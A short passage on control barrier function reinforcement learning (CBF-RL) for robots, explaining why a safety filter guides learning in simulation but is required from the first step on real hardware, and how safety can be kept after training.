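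CBF-RL trains in simulation, where a fall damages nothing, so it uses the filter to guide learning rather than to protect the robot. An agent that learns on the real machine needs the filter from the first step. To guarantee safety after training, the designer would have to either keep the filter or use a verifier to prove that the unfiltered policy satisfies the barrier condition throughout the safe set.
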